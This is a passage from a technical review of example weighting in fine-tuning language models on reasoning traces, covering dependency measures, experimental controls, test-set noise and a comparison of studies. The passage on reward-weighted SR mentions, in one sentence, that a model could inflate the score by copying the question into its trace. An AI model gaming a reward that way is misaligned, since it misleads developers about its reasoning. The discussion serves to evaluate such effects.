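In the earlier question about boxes of pens, the trace raised the probability of the answer from 0.02 to 0.98, a divergence of 0.86. If the probability stays at 0.02 for the first two-thirds of the trace and then jumps, CIR is about 0.57. In the question about Julius Caesar and the newspaper, the probability rose only from 0.90 to 0.99, so CIR would be about 0.03 at most if the probability rises steadily.

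The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether a separate model can get the answer from the trace alone. The tester deletes the answer from the trace and gives the rest to that model, here GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. Yu and colleagues point out that this standard is lenient, because a trace with missing steps can still score 1. The two answers can also match when both are wrong.

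Yu and colleagues applied both measures to Qwen2.5-3B before and after RL on 40 reasoning tasks. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17, although RL generally raised accuracy. To check whether the reasoning traces mattered, they also trained models to answer directly. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, the models that wrote traces scored about 5 points lower on average than the direct-answer models. On the other tasks, they scored 18 points higher. The two measures therefore seem to identify tasks where reasoning helps the model.

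They then chose eight tasks with CIR and SR near zero and fine-tuned the model on a few traces from a stronger model, o3-mini, before RL. The table gives approximate values at the end of RL.

| Expert traces used in SFT | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy ended at about 30% without SFT and between 50% and 63% with the larger sets of traces. SFT on good traces can therefore make answers depend more on reasoning, at least when RL follows. But Yu and colleagues trained only on the traces, without the final answers, so the result may not hold for ordinary SFT.

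Neither measure detects a shortcut that the model writes into its trace. Suppose the trace for the misleading apple problem is "Altogether means add, so 12 + 5 = 17". Cutting it before the sum may make 17 less likely, and another model can work out 17 from "12 + 5" without seeing the question. The trace would score well on both measures, so a developer still needs the altered problems. CIR also penalises long-winded traces. If the model reaches its answer a tenth of the way through and spends the rest of the trace checking it, CIR can't be much above 0.1.

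A developer who weights examples by a dependency score should judge the result by a different measure, because training may raise the score without improving the reasoning. Yu and colleagues faced this problem when they added SR to the RL reward, since a model could raise SR by copying the question into its trace. They built a stricter version of SR that deletes paraphrases of the question, and it also rose.

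Statistics about the trace alone can't replace these tests. Tian and colleagues report that GLOW raised average token entropy in maths traces from 0.36 to 0.71. They interpret this as broader exploration, but higher entropy doesn't show whether the answers depended on what the model explored.

### Controls for the weights

If weighted SFT does better than plain SFT on these tests, the developer still has to show that the choice of examples made the difference. The most useful control randomly shuffles the weights among the examples, which keeps the average weight, the largest weight and the effective sample size the same. If the weights change during training, each example should receive the whole sequence of weights from another example. If the program averages the loss over tokens, the weights should be shuffled only among examples of similar length. The DRIVE experiments included such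 a control.

Weighting can also change the size of the updates. In Xie and colleagues' published algorithm for CoPeD, the early epochs add up the losses in a batch, and the later ones take a weighted sum, with weights that add up to one. With two examples per batch, the per-device batch size they list, the total weight halves when weighting begins. The Adam optimiser corrects for most of this, though not immediately. A fair comparison tries the same range of learning rates for plain and weighted SFT and uses the best one for each.

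Tian and colleagues used the same maximum learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁵, for every model and method, but they also varied the overall scale of GLOW's weights from 0.8 to 1.5. Results changed little, so the scale of the loss is less likely to explain GLOW's gains.

Another control compares weighting with filtering at the same effective sample size. If weights on 10,000 examples give an effective sample size of 4,800, the developer also trains on the 4,800 examples with the highest weights and on a random 4,800, with the same number of updates in each run. If the filtered set does as well as the weighted set, weighting has no advantage over filtering. If the random set also does as well, the high-scoring examples are no better for training than random ones.

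The comparison should also give each method the same total compute, including any used for scoring. SART takes about 2.5 times as long as SFT, and in that time a developer could train the plain model for longer, use more data or tune it more thoroughly.

Finally, the shifted test set shouldn't influence any choice of settings or checkpoints. Cao and colleagues ranked 80 combinations of settings by a formula that gives 60% of the credit to robustness, which is also one of the results they report. Xie and colleagues chose the balance between CoPeD's two training tasks by the average score over all five benchmarks, four of which were the shifted sets. They also used the in-distribution test questions to compare five temperatures for the weights, and chose the one with the highest accuracy. Accuracy ranged from 64.8% to 69.8%.

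Shin and colleagues chose checkpoints using 200 training-task questions that they left out of the reported results. This keeps checkpoint selection separate from the final evaluation, but it may favour a checkpoint that relies on the shortcut, because the shortcut works on those questions. It would be safer to choose checkpoints on a second shifted set, different from the one used for the final result. Just Train Twice needed validation data of this kind to work well.

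### How much of a gain is noise

Small test sets can make a weighting method look better than it is. The AMC test in the GLOW experiments has 40 questions, so one answer is worth 2.5 points. If a model's accuracy is p on a test with n questions, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{40}} \approx 0.079$$

or about 7.9 points. After training on maths traces, Qwen2.5-7B scored 55% on AMC without weights and 60% with GLOW, a difference of two questions. Comparing the models question by question makes the test more sensitive, but not by enough to help here. Even if the two models disagreed on only those two questions, a coin toss for each would favour GLOW both times in one case out of four.

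| Questions in the test | Value of one answer (points) | Standard error at 55% (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2.5 | 7.9 |
| 500 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| 2,000 | 0.05 | 1.1 |
| 12,000 | 0.008 | 0.5 |

Averages over benchmarks can hide this problem because they usually count a small test as much as a large one. After training on MMLU questions, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 50.5% over four maths tests without weights and 55.8% with GLOW. The AMC score rose by 12.5 points, or five questions, which accounts for 3.1 points of the 5.3-point gain in the average. The average gain on the other three tests is 2.9 points.

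Choosing the best checkpoint adds to the noise. In one run on correct maths traces, Qwen2.5-7B scored 45%, 65%, 55% and 57.5% on AMC after 5, 10, 15 and 20 epochs. Reporting the best checkpoint instead of the last would have added 7.5 points, more than GLOW's apparent gain on that test.

A test with over a thousand questions may still be too small to compare variants of a method. Xie and colleagues tested parts of CoPeD's weighting formula on about 1,300 BBH questions. Accuracy was 58.5% without weights, 60.2% with the sum of the trace and answer losses, 59.8% with the difference between them, and 60.9% with both. Each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so we can't tell from these results whether adding the difference to the sum helps. The same model's gain on the easier of the two school science sets is more reliable, because it is 7.4 points and was measured on 2,376 questions.

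If two models disagree on 20% of the questions, a test needs about 600 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of five points at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a one-point difference takes almost 16,000. GLOW's weights added 1.1 points on average in general reasoning, so only a very large test can reliably detect such an effect for a single model.

Testing on more questions doesn't remove the variation between training runs, which comes from the order of the data and other random choices. GLOW raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 53.7% to 55.8%. With about 12,000 questions, that is more than three standard errors, so the choice of questions probably doesn't explain the gain. But Tian and colleagues report no repeated runs, and a second run of plain SFT might also have scored higher. The best evidence that the gain isn't just variation between runs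 is that the general-reasoning average rose for all five models, which would happen by chance once in 32 times.

Shin and colleagues trained their main model with three random seeds, which is enough to confirm some of their results. VETO beat SFT by 3.2 points on Perception Test. If the error ranges they report are standard deviations, that lead is more than five times the standard error of the difference. On the Vinoground benchmark, VETO led by 3.4 points, but its results varied much more between seeds, so the lead was 2.9 standard errors. With so few runs, it would have to be about 4 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level.

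### How the main studies compare

The table compares studies that weighted whole examples or adjusted each example's loss in a similar way. It also includes VETO, which uses no example weights, because it passed the most complete version of the four-way test. "None" in a cell means the study reports no such test.

| Study | Shortcut use measured | Shifted data | Effect of weights isolated | Model size (parameters) | Repeated runs |
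|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues, word overlap | Yes, with HANS | HANS | Yes, but no shuffled weights | BERT, about 0.1 billion | Several |
| SART, by Cao and colleagues | Yes, with misleading cues | Cue reversed in half the test | Yes, but no shuffled weights | 3.2 million | None |
| GLOW, by Tian and colleagues | None | Other subjects | Yes, but no shuffled weights | 3 to 32 billion | None |
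| CoPeD, by Xie and colleagues | None for the weights alone | Four other benchmarks | Yes, but no shuffled weights | 7 billion | None |
| DRIVE | None | General skills, to measure forgetting | Yes, with shuffled weights | 8 billion for the shuffled control | Five for the main result, one for the shuffled control |
| Learned-Mixin +H, as run by Shin and colleagues | Yes, with text-only questions | None | Compared with SFT on the same data | 7 billion | None |
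| VETO, by Shin and colleagues | Yes, with text-only questions | Six benchmarks | Not applicable | 7 billion for the main model | Three |

The shortcut column is empty for GLOW, DRIVE and CoPeD's weights on their own, so no study in the table has tested whether example weights reduce shortcut use in a large language model trained on reasoning traces. SART, GLOW, CoPeD and the Learned-Mixin +H test also lack repeated runs, and only DRIVE has a shuffled control.
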